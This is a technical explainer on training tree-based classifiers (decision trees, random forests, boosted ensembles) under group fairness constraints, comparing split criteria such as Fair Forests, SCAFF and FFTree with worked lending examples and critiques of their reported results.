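# Group fairness constraints for random forests, boosted trees and other classifiers not trained by gradient descent

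## What does fairness require of a tree-based classifier, and why is it hard to train for?

A classifier is a program that uses patterns in past cases to sort new ones into categories, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will default. A group fairness constraint limits how differently the classifier may treat groups defined by a sensitive attribute, such as sex or race. For example, a lender might require that approval rates for men and women differ by no more than two percentage points.

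Many methods for imposing such a limit are designed for models trained by gradient descent, such as neural networks. Gradient descent repeatedly makes small adjustments to the model's numerical settings to lower the loss, a number that measures the model's error. Adding a penalty for unfairness to the loss is a small change to this process. Decision trees, and the random forests and boosted ensembles that combine them, are not trained this way, yet they are used for many decisions about credit, fraud, hiring and bail.

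### From one tree to an ensemble

A decision tree is a flowchart of yes/no questions. Every case that reaches the same end point, or leaf, gets the same prediction. Marton's doctoral thesis, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), gives a small example from simulated bank data. The tree first rejects applicants who already have a loan with the bank, then those with an account balance below 10,354.5. The remaining applicants get credit if they are older than 26.5. Anyone reading the tree can see that its last question is about age, which US law protects as a sensitive attribute in lending, according to the survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022).

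The standard way to grow a tree is greedy. The algorithm starts with all the training cases in one pile, tries every available question, keeps the one that best separates the labels, and repeats this inside each of the two new piles until it hits a stopping rule such as a maximum depth. "Best" needs a score, the split criterion, and two are common. If a share p of the cases in a pile repaid, then

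- entropy is H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)
- Gini impurity is G = 1 − p² − (1 − p)²

Both are zero when everyone in the pile has the same label and largest when the pile is half and half. Information gain is the entropy of the pile before the split minus the average entropy of the two resulting piles, weighted by size.

Take 100 past applicants, 50 of whom repaid, so that the entropy is 1. Suppose 40 of them had another unpaid loan and only 8 of those 40 repaid, while 42 of the other 60 did. The two piles have entropies of 0.72 and 0.88, the weighted average is 0.82, and the question about unpaid loans therefore has an information gain of 0.18. The algorithm computes this number for every question it could ask and takes the largest. (With Gini the same split lowers impurity from 0.50 to 0.38.)

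Greedy growing is fast, but it chooses each split without considering later ones. If repayment depends on whether exactly one of two conditions holds, splitting on either condition alone may give no information gain, so the algorithm has no reason to pick either. Marton gives a milder example from real data on survival after a heart attack. The greedy tree splits first on a score for heart-wall motion. A clearly better tree splits first on fluid around the heart and then uses a different wall-motion threshold on each branch. Finding the best possible tree is NP-hard, and in practice the search quickly becomes unmanageable as trees get deeper. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) cites several studies in which globally optimal trees were a few percentage points more accurate than greedy ones on new data.

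Even optimal single trees are rarely competitive on complex tasks, so practitioners combine them. A random forest grows many trees independently, each on a random sample of the data, and averages their votes or scores with equal weight. Individual trees overfit their samples, and averaging cancels much of the resulting error.

Gradient boosting adds trees in sequence. The model's raw score for a case x after t rounds is a sum,

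F_t(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_t(x),

and a smooth S-shaped function turns that sum into a probability. Each new tree fits the gradient of the loss at the current predictions. Roughly, if an applicant repaid but the model so far gives her a 30% chance of repaying, the gradient for her case points upward, and the next tree will raise the scores in whichever leaf she lands in, as long as most of her neighbours in that leaf need raising too. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the best-known implementations.

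Trees now have serious competition from neural networks, including tabular foundation models, which are trained in advance on a huge number of tables. Given the labelled rows of a new table as context, a foundation model predicts the unlabelled ones with no further training. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared boosted trees, ordinary neural networks and an older version of the foundation model TabPFN, all with default settings, on 1,815 datasets of modest size. Boosted trees were best on 31.6% of the datasets, neural networks on 33.9% and TabPFN on 34.5%. The trees were much faster than the neural networks and did relatively well when features had lopsided distributions, as incomes and account balances usually do.

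The evidence on larger tables conflicts. According to Prior Labs' report on its own model, *TabPFN-3* (2026), the newest version beats boosted trees tuned for eight hours on datasets of up to a million rows and 200 features. In *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark of 142 datasets, foundation models match or beat tuned trees and tuned conventional neural networks up to 100,000 training rows, but TabPFN-3 falls far behind both on the 22 larger datasets. Some of the people who built TabPFN-3 also worked on that benchmark, so its less favourable result deserves some extra weight. *Beyond IID* also found that foundation models still need a lot of computation at prediction time, and TabPFN-3's free licence covers only research and internal evaluation. *OT-FairBoost* (Shilova, Sakho and colleagues, 2026) describes boosted trees as still highly competitive when hardware is limited. A bank with millions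 of past transactions and a need for quick answers has good reasons to stay with trees for now.

### Four definitions of group fairness

Deleting the sensitive attribute from the data does not reliably prevent discrimination, because other features often predict that attribute. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call these features "redundant encodings" in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. For example, a tree trained without race can still split on postcode. Group fairness definitions therefore compare a model's decisions across groups, regardless of how the model works inside.

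Write Y for the true outcome (1 if the applicant would repay), Ŷ for the decision (1 for approval) and S for the sensitive attribute, with groups a and b. P(Ŷ = 1 | S = a) is the probability of approval given membership of group a. Four definitions matter for tree-based models:

- Demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | S = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = b). Each group gets the favourable prediction at the same rate.
- Equal opportunity: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = b). Among people who would repay, each group gets approval at the same rate. This is the true positive rate. Its complement, the false negative rate, is then equal too.
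- Predictive equality: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, S = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, S = b). Among people who would default, each group gets approval at the same rate, the false positive rate.
- Equalized odds: equal opportunity and predictive equality together.

The fairness gap is the difference between the groups in whichever rate the definition compares. An invented lender makes the differences concrete:

| | Group a | Group b |
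|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 30 |
| … of whom the model approves | 48 | 24 |
| Would default | 40 | 70 |
| … of whom the model approves | 10 | 7 |

Whether the model's decisions are fair depends on the definition. The model approves 58 people in group a and 31 in group b, so the demographic parity gap is 27 percentage points. The true positive rate is 48/60 = 80% in group a and 24/30 = 80% in group b, so equal opportunity holds exactly. The false positive rates are 10/40 = 25% and 7/70 = 10%, so the predictive equality gap is 15 points. Equalized odds fails because it requires both the true and false positive rates to match.

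In practice, a constraint has a tolerance, such as a true positive rate gap of at most 5 points. Some rules compare rates as a ratio. The "80% rule" in the American legal literature tests whether one group's selection rate is below four fifths of the other's. Here the ratio is 31/58, or 53%.

The right definition of fairness depends on how mistakes affect people. In lending, a false positive is a loan to someone who will not repay it. In fraud detection or bail decisions, a positive prediction counts against the person, and a false positive can mean freezing an innocent customer's account or jailing a defendant who would not have reoffended. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, and reported that black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly labelled high-risk. The developer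 disputed the analysis.

Demographic parity has drawn the most criticism. Hardt and colleagues make two objections, both of which they trace to earlier work by Dwork and others. First, demographic parity allows a lender to pick qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, as long as the percentages match. This can happen without malice, simply because the training data contain few members of the second group. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) adds that a classifier can satisfy the definition with accurate predictions for one group and random ones for the other. Second, demographic parity forbids the perfect classifier whenever the groups really differ in their outcomes. In the table above, a model that made no mistakes would approve 60 people in group a and 30 in group b, a gap of 30 points, compared with 27 for the flawed model. Equalized odds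 and equal opportunity always permit the perfect classifier.

That argument is strongest if the labels can be trusted. If group b's lower repayment rate in the records reflects, for example, worse loan terms in the past, then matching the records perfectly is a less attractive ideal and demographic parity is easier to defend. We cannot tell from the definitions, which involve only Y, Ŷ and S, whether the labels are trustworthy.

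### A gap of zero is easy to reach

If the lender refused everyone, all four definitions would hold, because both groups would have an approval rate, true positive rate and false positive rate of 0%. Approving everyone also satisfies them, with all three rates at 100%. Hardt and colleagues mention this as the trivial way to satisfy equalized odds. Deciding each application by coin flip would satisfy all four definitions too, on average.

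Refusing all 200 applicants in the table would be right 110 times, or 55%, against 82.5% for the model, so its low accuracy shows that it is a poor classifier. In fraud data, accuracy can hide this problem. If 1% of transactions are fraudulent, a model that flags nothing is 99% accurate and perfectly fair by every definition above. A fairness result on such data means little unless it comes with a measure of how many frauds the model catches. This matters for trees in particular because a heavily constrained tree can shrink to a single leaf, which is a constant classifier.

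Sometimes a constant classifier is even the best one that the constraint allows. Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021), in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*, prove that there are populations where no classifier that meets equal opportunity exactly is more accurate than giving everyone the same answer. Their small example has one yes/no feature and two groups. Scaled to 160 people, it looks like this:

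| | People | True outcome positive |
|---|---|---|
| Group a, feature absent | 60 | 27 |
| Group a, feature present | 20 | 15 |
| Group b, feature absent | 40 | 30 |
| Group b, feature present | 40 | 32 |

Saying yes to everyone is correct for 104 of the 160 people, or 65%. No is the better guess only in the first cell, and saying no there raises the total to 110. But the true positive rate in group a then falls to 15/42, about 36%, while group b's stays at 100%. To make the rates equal again, the classifier must say no to enough people in group b to lower their rate to 36% too, which loses at least about 27 correct answers to keep a gain of 6. Saying no to only some of the 60 people in the first cell doesn't help either, because each correct answer gained in group a means losing more than four in group b. So the best fair classifier says yes to all 160 people.

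The proof assumes noisy labels, meaning that people with identical features can have different outcomes, as is certainly true in credit data. It shows that such a case exists under an exact constraint, but it doesn't establish how often real populations lose this much accuracy. Allowing a tolerance of a few points usually recovers some of the loss.

### Two separate obstacles to training

Gradient descent needs quantities that change smoothly, so that a slightly different setting gives a slightly different loss. Fairness constraints on trees break this requirement in two places, which need different remedies.

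One obstacle is the model itself, whose settings are the feature each node tests, the threshold it uses and the predictions in the leaves. In Marton's example, a node has a balance threshold of 10,354.5. If no applicant in the data has a balance between 10,300 and 10,400, every threshold in that range sends the same people the same way, so the loss does not change. Moving the threshold past someone's balance sends that person to the other branch, possibly with a different prediction. The slope of the loss with respect to the threshold is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. The choice of feature is even harder to adjust gradually, because there is nothing halfway between testing balance and testing age.

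The other obstacle is the fairness rate, and it would exist even for a neural network. A rate counts decisions, which depend only on whether each score is above or below a cut-off. Suppose the lender approves everyone with a score above 0.5. Raising one applicant in group b from 0.41 to 0.49 leaves the group's approval rate unchanged, while raising her from 0.49 to 0.51 increases it by a full percentage point. Again the slope is zero or undefined, so it gives gradient descent no direction. Accuracy has the same problem, which is why ordinary training minimises a smooth loss instead of the error count. Fairness methods similarly replace the rate with a surrogate, a smooth function of the scores that roughly follows it. As Shilova and colleagues point out about one such method for boosted trees, training then enforces the surrogate and not the rate itself. A model can therefore meet the constraint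 on the surrogate and still violate the one on the rate.

Of the two obstacles, neural networks and logistic regression face only the jumps in the rates. A single greedy tree faces both, and it has a further difficulty because the fairness gap depends on all the leaves of the finished tree, but the algorithm chooses one split at a time, before the other branches are complete.

Random forest training grows each tree separately using a split criterion, then averages the trees' scores. One can write down a smooth loss for the averaged scores, but no training step would use its gradient.

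Boosting is a middle case. It has no gradient with respect to its splits, which it chooses greedily like any other tree learner, but it does have one with respect to its scores F(x), and each new tree fits that gradient. Any fairness penalty that is a smooth function of the scores can therefore be added to the ordinary loss. The fit is looser than in a neural network because all cases in a leaf receive the same adjustment. A tree cannot raise one applicant's score without raising the scores of everyone else in her leaf, whatever their group.

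Other models not trained by gradient descent are more like random forests. A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies decides the case. Algorithms such as CORELS find the best list by discrete search over a fixed set of candidate rules, using proofs to skip most of the possible lists. The search has no gradient to follow, but because it compares whole lists, it can check the actual fairness rate of each one instead of a surrogate. A nearest-neighbour classifier predicts by a vote among the most similar past cases and has hardly any training step to modify, so only the stored data, the measure of similarity and the share of votes needed for approval can be changed.

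Switching from trees to a tabular foundation model does not by itself make fairness easier to train for, even though these models are neural networks. *Beyond IID* tested them without adjusting their weights to the dataset. Used this way, they have no training run on the lender's own data where a fairness term could be added, though fine-tuning would provide one.

Some researchers have changed how trees handle discrete splits so that they can be trained by gradient descent. *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* (2026) reviews two approaches. Soft routing sends each case down both branches with probabilities that vary smoothly, which gives the whole tree a gradient but makes the model harder to read. The other approach uses hard splits for prediction and replaces them with a smooth function only when computing the gradient. Marton's method is of this second type, and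 it extends to ensembles. Such trees could take a fairness penalty much as a neural network does, though they would still need a surrogate for the rate. They remain a specialist tool, and the rest of the fairness literature on trees mostly deals with ordinary ones.

### Before, during or after training

Researchers classify fairness methods by when they apply. Pre-processing changes the training data before an ordinary learner uses it, for instance by giving some cases more weight or flipping the labels of cases near the decision boundary. In-processing enforces fairness while the model trains. Post-processing changes a finished model or its outputs, for instance by setting a different cut-off for each group. Of the 341 papers that Hort and colleagues had collected by 2022, 123 used pre-processing, 212 in-processing and 56 post-processing, with some papers in more than one category.

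Pre-processing and post-processing suit tree-based models because neither needs a gradient or access to the learner's internals. Pre-processing repairs the data, but this does not guarantee that a model trained on them will meet the fairness target, because the learner can find new differences between the groups. Post-processing can hit the target rates much more directly, but it cannot change the trained model, and group-specific cut-offs require knowing each person's group at the moment of decision. Researchers disagree about how much accuracy these methods lose compared with building fairness in from the start.

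Both obstacles apply to in-processing. It is by far the largest category in the survey, yet Shilova and colleagues, reviewing the work on gradient-boosted trees four years later, discuss only three earlier in-processing methods. In-processing methods can intervene in the training of a tree-based model in several quite different ways. A method may change the split criterion so that the algorithm accounts for fairness each time it splits the data. It may replace greedy growing with a search over whole trees under an explicit fairness constraint. In boosting, it may leave the tree-growing code alone and change the gradient that the next tree fits.

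## Can fairness be built into how a tree chooses its splits?

A tree-growing algorithm can use any split criterion it can compute, even one without a gradient, so the criterion is the simplest place to bring fairness into training. Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy (2010) were the first to try this, in *Discrimination aware decision tree learning*. They combined a new split criterion with a step that changes the predictions of some leaves once the tree is complete.

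### Two gains, three ways to combine them

For every candidate question, the 2010 algorithm computes the information gain on the label, IG_Y, and on the sensitive attribute, IG_S. A high IG_S means the answer helps predict a person's group. Kamiran and colleagues tried three ways of combining the two numbers: the difference IG_Y − IG_S, the ratio IG_Y / IG_S and the sum IG_Y + IG_S.

Suppose a tree is trained on 100 past loan applicants, of whom 50 were approved and 50 are men. The algorithm can split on income or on savings, and either split produces two sets of 50. Splitting on income gives one set that is 80% approved and 80% men, and another that is 20% approved and 20% men. Splitting on savings gives sets that are 70% and 30% approved, and each is half men and half women.

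| | Gain on label | Gain on sex | Difference | Ratio | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income split | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0 | 1 | 0.556 |
| Savings split | 0.119 | 0 | 0.119 | infinite | 0.119 |

An ordinary tree would split on income. The difference and the ratio both favour savings, as intended. But the ratio is erratic. A nearly useless question with a label gain of 0.001 and a sex gain of 0.0001 has a ratio of 10, so it would also beat the income split.

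The sum favours income even more strongly than an ordinary tree does, which makes sense only because the algorithm relabels leaves in a second step. Suppose the finished tree approves too few women, and one of the leaves labelled "refuse" contains ten women, four of whom were approved in the records. Switching that leaf to "approve" raises the number of errors from four to six and the approval rate among the 50 women by 20 percentage points. If the leaf instead contained five men and five women, again with four past approvals, switching it would also add two errors, but it would raise both groups' approval rates by 10 points and leave the gap unchanged. Relabelling therefore works best on leaves dominated by one group, and the sum produces such leaves.

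*FairUDT* (Zahid, Ali and colleagues, 2025), which Kamiran co-wrote, looks back on these experiments. It reports that neither the difference nor the ratio reduced discrimination much, and that the team adopted the sum because it did better when followed by relabelling. The 2010 paper reported less discrimination than earlier methods with little loss of accuracy, but that result was for the sum and relabelling together, and much of the improvement probably came from the relabelling.

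FairUDT deliberately picks the question that most increases the distance between the two groups' outcomes within the resulting piles. With squared distance, a pile in which 80% of men and 40% of women were approved scores (0.8 − 0.4)² + (0.2 − 0.6)² = 0.32. (Zahid and colleagues found that another measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, suited the task better.) Each leaf of the finished tree contains people with similar features whose outcomes differed by group. The method then corrects labels in the leaves with the largest differences, and any ordinary classifier can learn from the corrected data. A FairUDT tree is therefore mainly a tool for finding and repairing discrimination in the records, and its criterion would be a bad one for a tree that makes the decisions itself.

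### Fair Forests and its perfect scores

Raff, Sylvester and Mills (2018), in *Fair Forests*, returned to subtraction and used it to grow random forests. They described their method as the first of its kind, although the difference of two gains is Kamiran's. Their version uses Gini impurity, rescaled so that it always runs from 0 to 1:

I = (1 − Σ pᵢ²) / (1 − 1/k)

Here k is the number of categories and pᵢ is the share of cases in category i. Without the rescaling, an attribute with many categories could reach a higher impurity than a yes/no label, so the two gains being subtracted would be on different scales. With two categories, rescaling doubles the usual value. In the loan example, the income split gains 0.36 on both the label and sex, while the savings split gains 0.16 on the label and 0 on sex, so the algorithm still chooses savings.

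The method has no setting for how much weight to give fairness. Raff and colleagues present this as an advantage, since random forests often work well without tuning and other fair learners need two or three extra settings. But a lender who finds the result too inaccurate or not fair enough has nothing to adjust.

They also allowed the sensitive attribute to be a number, such as age. The penalty then depends on how far the average age in each new pile lies from the average before the split, measured in standard deviations. (The formula as printed subtracts this distance from 1, which would penalise the harmless splits. Anyone reimplementing the method should follow the description in the text.)

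The experiments covered three datasets. German Credit has 1,000 loan applicants labelled as good or bad risks. Adult has 45,222 people from a US census, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Heritage Health has 147,471 patients, and the task is to predict who will spend at least a day in hospital. The sensitive attribute is sex in Adult and age in the other two. The gap below is the difference between the groups' average predictions. For yes/no predictions, this is the demographic parity gap.

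| | Ordinary forest: accuracy | Gap (points) | Fair forest: accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 69.7% | 0.6 | 70.0% | 0 |
| Adult | 85.0% | 30.4 | 75.3% | 0 |
| Heritage Health | 84.7% | 0.1 | 84.7% | 0 |

The fair forests also scored zero, the best possible score, on inconsistency, which is the average difference between a person's prediction and the predictions for the most similar people. But a forest that gave everyone the same answer would get these same results.

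In German Credit, 700 of the 1,000 applicants are good risks, so calling everyone a good risk is right 70.0% of the time. *Local Statistical Parity for the Estimation of Fair Decision Trees* (Quintanilla and Van Horebeek, 2025) reports that 34,014 of the 45,222 people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, so predicting that for everyone is right 75.2% of the time. The fair forest's 75.3% is 0.1 percentage points higher, a difference that a slightly different mix of people in the test data could explain.

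In a further experiment, Raff and colleagues retrained the fair forest once for every feature in the data, treating each in turn as the sensitive attribute. On German Credit, with 20 features, and Heritage Health, with 149, the gap was always zero and the accuracy never changed. If the forest had distinguished between people, its accuracy would surely have changed at least slightly when the sensitive attribute was housing instead of age. For these two datasets, it's hard to think of any explanation except that the forest gave everyone the same prediction.

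On Adult, the forest did at least make splits, since Raff and colleagues could measure which features it relied on. Family relationship stayed at the top of the importance ranking, while education and capital gains lost almost all their importance, which they attribute to those features being correlated with sex. But a tree can make many splits and still predict "low income" in every leaf if low earners are the majority in each. Protecting other features on Adult did not always have such a drastic effect. Accuracy averaged about 80% across them, and the gap fell to zero only for sex.

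German Credit and Heritage Health therefore provide almost no evidence about the method, because the ordinary forest's predictions were already nearly constant there, with inconsistencies of 0.002 and 0.0005. The tiny rises in accuracy probably occurred because the penalty removed the ordinary forest's few predictions against the majority, more of which were wrong than right. Raff and colleagues instead took the rises as a sign that the fairness term can improve a model. Near-constant predictions also cast doubt on their finding that single trees did better when age was protected as a number than when it was protected only as over or under 25. The largest gap at any age cut-off fell from 2.2 to 0.5 points on German Credit, but the predictions of both kinds of tree varied little.

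The problem was hard to see in the rankings because methods were scored by accuracy minus the gap. On Adult, the fair forest scored 0.753 despite having learned nothing, while the ordinary forest, which can tell high earners from low earners, scored 0.546. The only competitor to beat the fair forest on Adult was a fair version of naive Bayes (a simple classifier that combines the evidence from each feature separately). It was 78.5% accurate with a gap of 1.4 points, and most lenders would prefer it to the fair forest.

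### A penalty with a dial

Fair Forests puts a fixed price on information about the group. Pereira Barata, Takes and colleagues (2023), in *Fair tree classifier using strong demographic parity*, made the price adjustable. Their criterion, SCAFF, also replaces impurity with AUC. The AUC of a score is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. SCAFF uses one AUC for how well the scores separate the labels and another for how well they separate the groups:

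SCAFF = (1 − Θ) · |2 · AUC(label) − 1| − Θ · |2 · AUC(group) − 1|

At Θ = 0 only the label counts, and at Θ = 1 only fairness does.

When a split makes two piles, each term is the difference between two shares. The income split puts 80% of the approved applicants and 20% of the refused ones in one pile, so its label term is 0.6. Its group term is also 0.6, because that pile holds 80% of the men and 20% of the women. The savings split has a label term of 0.4 and a group term of 0. The scores are therefore 0.6 − 1.2Θ for income and 0.4 − 0.4Θ for savings. The algorithm chooses income when Θ is below 0.25 and savings when it is above.

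The algorithm also divides the improvement by a measure of how evenly the question splits the cases (1 for two equal halves) and rejects any split with a negative result. With several sensitive attributes, it uses the largest group term. Pereira Barata and colleagues illustrate this with ten people and a split whose AUC is 0.8 for the label, 0.6 for gender and 0.917 for race. At Θ = 0.5 the result is −0.117, so the algorithm rejects the split because it separates people by race.

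The measure uses AUC because a lender may change its cut-off after training, for instance to lend less in a recession. A demographic parity gap of zero at a cut-off of 0.5 doesn't guarantee a small gap at 0.7. AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off, and Pereira Barata and colleagues present their measure as fairness over the whole range of cut-offs.

A group AUC of 0.5 does not guarantee demographic parity at every cut-off, although *Fair Tree Learning* (Pereira Barata, Takes and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, treats the two as equivalent. Suppose everyone in group a scores 0.5, while half of group b score 0.1 and the other half 0.9. The group AUC is 0.5, so the penalty is zero. Yet with a cut-off of 0.7, the lender approves nobody in group a and half of group b.

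On real data, the group AUC and the demographic parity gap tend to move together. The 2021 version varied Θ on a recidivism dataset, with sex as the sensitive attribute, and checked nine cut-offs. The correlation between the two measures was at least 0.84 at every cut-off. The group AUC's correlation with the true positive rate gap fell as low as 0.57, which is expected because the criterion compares whole groups, not just the people in each group who share the same true outcome.

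SCAFF's results are much better evidence for fair splitting than those of Fair Forests. The 2021 experiments used forests of 500 trees with a maximum depth of 4. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, with age as the sensitive attribute, a Θ of 0.9 lowered the group AUC by about 0.3 and the label AUC by only 0.1. On Adult, with race and sex both protected, a Θ of 0.7 brought both group AUCs down to 0.55 while the label AUC stayed above 0.8. The forest had therefore not collapsed into scoring everyone the same, which would give a label AUC of 0.5.

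Penalising only the largest group term can increase the disparity for other groups. When Pereira Barata and colleagues treated each combination of race and sex as its own group, the worst disparity shrank, but the one for non-white men grew slightly. SCAFF did better than Kamiran's criteria in both the 2021 and 2023 versions. The 2021 comparison was somewhat lopsided because SCAFF had eleven settings and each older criterion had only one. The 2023 version paired the older criteria with adjustable leaf relabelling, and SCAFF still did better on the Adult dataset.

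### Limits instead of prices

With a penalty, a split can be chosen no matter how much information it gives about the group, as long as its gain on the label is large enough. FFTree, which Castelnovo and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a limit instead. At each node, the algorithm discards every split that exceeds the permitted level on any chosen fairness measure, then picks the remaining split with the highest information gain on the label. If no split remains, the node becomes a leaf.

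Bagriacik and Otero (2024), in *Multiple fairness criteria in decision tree learning*, tested FFTree on 23 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute from 14 datasets, with limits from 0 to 0.2. On nine combinations, FFTree found no acceptable question even for the first split and built no tree. On the other 14, changing the limit made no difference. On Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute, FFTree's tree had two nodes, compared with 2,138 for C4.5, a standard tree-growing algorithm. FFTree had a smaller demographic parity gap than C4.5 (2.9 points versus 18.0), but also lower accuracy (80.3% versus 85.0%) and AUC (0.584 versus 0.756).

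The collapse can again look like success when methods are compared only on accuracy and fairness. On predicting violent reoffending in the COMPAS data, with race as the sensitive attribute, FFTree was the most accurate of the five methods at 83.7%. But its AUC was 0.500, all its fairness gaps were zero and its predictions were perfectly consistent, so it almost certainly predicted the same outcome for everyone.

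Bagriacik and Otero's own algorithm, Fair-C4.5, ranks the available questions by information gain and by four fairness measures. The most accurate version excludes questions whose fairness ranks are too poor, then multiplies each remaining question's information gain rank by the sum of its fairness ranks. Its trees were usually about as large as ordinary ones, but they were not much fairer. On Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute, the demographic parity gap fell from 18.0 to 13.3 points and accuracy fell from 85.0% to 82.3%. Across all 23 combinations, the gap changed by more than five points only twice. It fell from 45.9 to 18.3 points on a Dutch census and rose from 2.5 to 10.3 points on German Credit with age as the sensitive attribute.

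Ranking probably explains much of this, because the fairest available split gets the top rank even if it still divides the groups very unevenly. The tree therefore keeps growing where a strict limit would have stopped it. Bagriacik and Otero (2025) have since moved the fairness test to when the algorithm prunes a finished C4.5 tree.

### Penalty, limit, backtracking or two trees

The studies so far used different data and measures, so their results are hard to compare. Stempel, Cerrato and Kramer (2025), in *Exploring the Design Space of Fair Tree Learning Algorithms*, tested four designs for single trees under the same conditions:

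- The penalty design maximises (1 − γ) · IG_Y − γ · IG_S, which is Kamiran's difference with an adjustable weight γ.
- The limit design maximises IG_Y among questions with IG_S ≤ γ and makes a leaf if there are none.
- The backtracking design has the same limit, but when a branch runs out of acceptable questions, the algorithm goes back up and tries a different split there.
- The two-tree design grows one ordinary tree and a second tree that always picks the question with the lowest gain on the sensitive attribute, whatever its gain on the label. The prediction is a weighted average of the two trees' probabilities, with weight γ on the second.

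The fifth method, a baseline, was an ordinary tree with a separate cut-off for each group, chosen after training. Stempel and colleagues used Adult and the Dutch census with sex as the sensitive attribute, and COMPAS with race. They randomly divided each dataset 15 times, using two thirds for training and one third for testing. In every round they chose the trees' size limits by cross-validation and ran each method with 50 values of γ, or of the tolerance for the baseline. They stopped the backtracking method's search for size limits after ten hours per dataset because it was so slow.

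The 50 settings trace a curve, with AUC on one axis and 1 minus the demographic parity gap on the other. Stempel and colleagues summarised each curve by the area under it, which is at most 0.5. The number in brackets is how many of the 50 settings gave distinct results, on average.

| | Adult | COMPAS | Dutch census |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 0.451 (10.7) | 0.402 (8.0) | 0.464 (2.9) |
| Limit | 0.448 (8.1) | 0.400 (7.9) | 0.459 (3.0) |
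| Limit with backtracking | 0.220 (3.9) | 0.430 (5.1) | 0.455 (2.1) |
| Two trees | 0.434 (23.7) | 0.402 (12.5) | 0.463 (4.3) |
| Group cut-offs (baseline) | 0.339 (28.5) | 0.406 (36.1) | 0.419 (47.7) |

Among the four tree designs, the penalty did best on Adult and the Dutch census, but its lead was not statistically significant. Backtracking did significantly better than the others on COMPAS but far worse on Adult, where its score also varied widely between rounds (mean 0.220, standard deviation 0.207).

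The areas deserve little weight because the measure favours models that are fair but inaccurate. Stempel and colleagues extend each curve to a perfect AUC of 1, at the fairness of the least fair model on it. A method that never produces an accurate but unfair model is therefore scored as highly fair at levels of accuracy it never reached. If all 50 settings gave everyone the same answer, the area would be 0.5, the best possible score. Backtracking's lead on COMPAS came from about five distinct results that lay close together, so it may partly reflect this flaw. The baseline's low scores are equally hard to interpret, since Stempel and colleagues warn that its steep curves may lower its area. They also warn that no single number fully captures a curve.

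The counts in brackets show that 50 settings of the penalty produced about three different results on the Dutch census. A tree changes only when a new γ leads to a different split at some node, so a small change in γ often has no effect and the next one can change the whole tree. A lender who wants a gap of at most 5 points may find that one setting gives 12 and the next gives 1. Averaging two trees gives finer control, and it is much faster because the same two trees can be used for every γ.

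### Why fair splits do not guarantee a fair tree

All these criteria judge one split at a time. Quintanilla and Van Horebeek prove that this is enough to make the whole tree fair in one special case. If every split sends left the same share of each group's members who reach it, the finished tree satisfies demographic parity exactly.

The proof tracks the share of each group that reaches each node. Everyone starts at the root. If the first split sends 60% of both men and women to the left, and the next sends half of each to the left again, then 30% of each group reaches that node. By the same reasoning, both groups reach every leaf at equal rates. A group's approval rate is the total share of its members who reach leaves that approve, so the approval rates are equal too. The argument also works for equal opportunity when restricted to people who would repay, although Quintanilla and Van Horebeek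 leave other fairness definitions to future work.

Useful splits in real data are rarely perfectly balanced between groups, so practical methods allow some imbalance at each split, and small imbalances add up. Suppose a tree approves only applicants who pass three tests in a row, and that 90% of the men and 80% of the women who reach each test pass it. If equal numbers of men and women start, each split has an information gain on sex of about 0.014, which would satisfy a limit of 0.02. But 73% of men and 51% of women pass all three tests, a gap of 22 percentage points.

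Quintanilla and Van Horebeek's algorithm, C-LRT, fits a small logistic regression to each feature at each node and limits how strongly the result may vary with the sensitive attribute. They tested it on four datasets, with 30 random divisions into training and test data. Stricter limits made the trees fairer on average but also produced more trees with a single leaf. At some intermediate limits, single-leaf trees were rare and the others were still clearly fairer than unconstrained trees. Finding those limits takes trial and error on each dataset.

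A penalty also doesn't account for how many people a split affects. If 2% of men and 2% of women reach a node, splitting it can change the demographic parity gap by at most 2 percentage points, whereas a split at the root can change it by up to 100. Information gain is an average over the people at the node, so the criteria above apply the same penalty in both places. The algorithm may reject a useful split deep in the tree to prevent a disparity that would have had little effect on the overall gap.

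Finally, a tree can contain an unbalanced split and still approve men and women at the same rate. The income split sends 80% of men and 20% of women to the high-income branch, so a tree that stops there and approves only that branch has a gap of 60 points. But suppose the tree also splits high earners by debt and low earners by job security, and each of these splits leads to approval for half the men and half the women who reach it. The tree then approves 40% + 10% = 50% of men and 10% + 40% = 50% of women. Backtracking doesn't help the algorithm find this tree, because the algorithm still applies the limit to each split separately and the income split always exceeds it.

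## Does a forest of fair trees make fair decisions?

A random forest can treat groups unequally even if every tree in it treats them equally. The forest averages the trees' scores or counts their votes, then compares the result with a cut-off. Averaging preserves one kind of fairness exactly, but applying the cut-off can undo it.

### Equal mean scores survive averaging

Fitzsimons, Al Ali and colleagues (2018), in *A General Framework for Fair Regression*, work with a weaker requirement than demographic parity. They ask only that the average score be the same in each group, for example that the mean predicted chance of repayment be equal for men and women. Write m_a(f) for the mean score that a tree f gives to group a. For a forest F that averages T trees,

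m_a(F) − m_b(F) = (1/T) · Σ [m_a(f_t) − m_b(f_t)]

A forest's gap in mean scores between groups is the average of its trees' gaps. It is therefore zero if every tree's gap is zero, and it cannot exceed the worst tree's. A boosted model's raw score is a sum of trees, so it also has equal group means if every tree does. The probabilities the model reports may still have unequal means, because the S-shaped function that produces them does not preserve averages.

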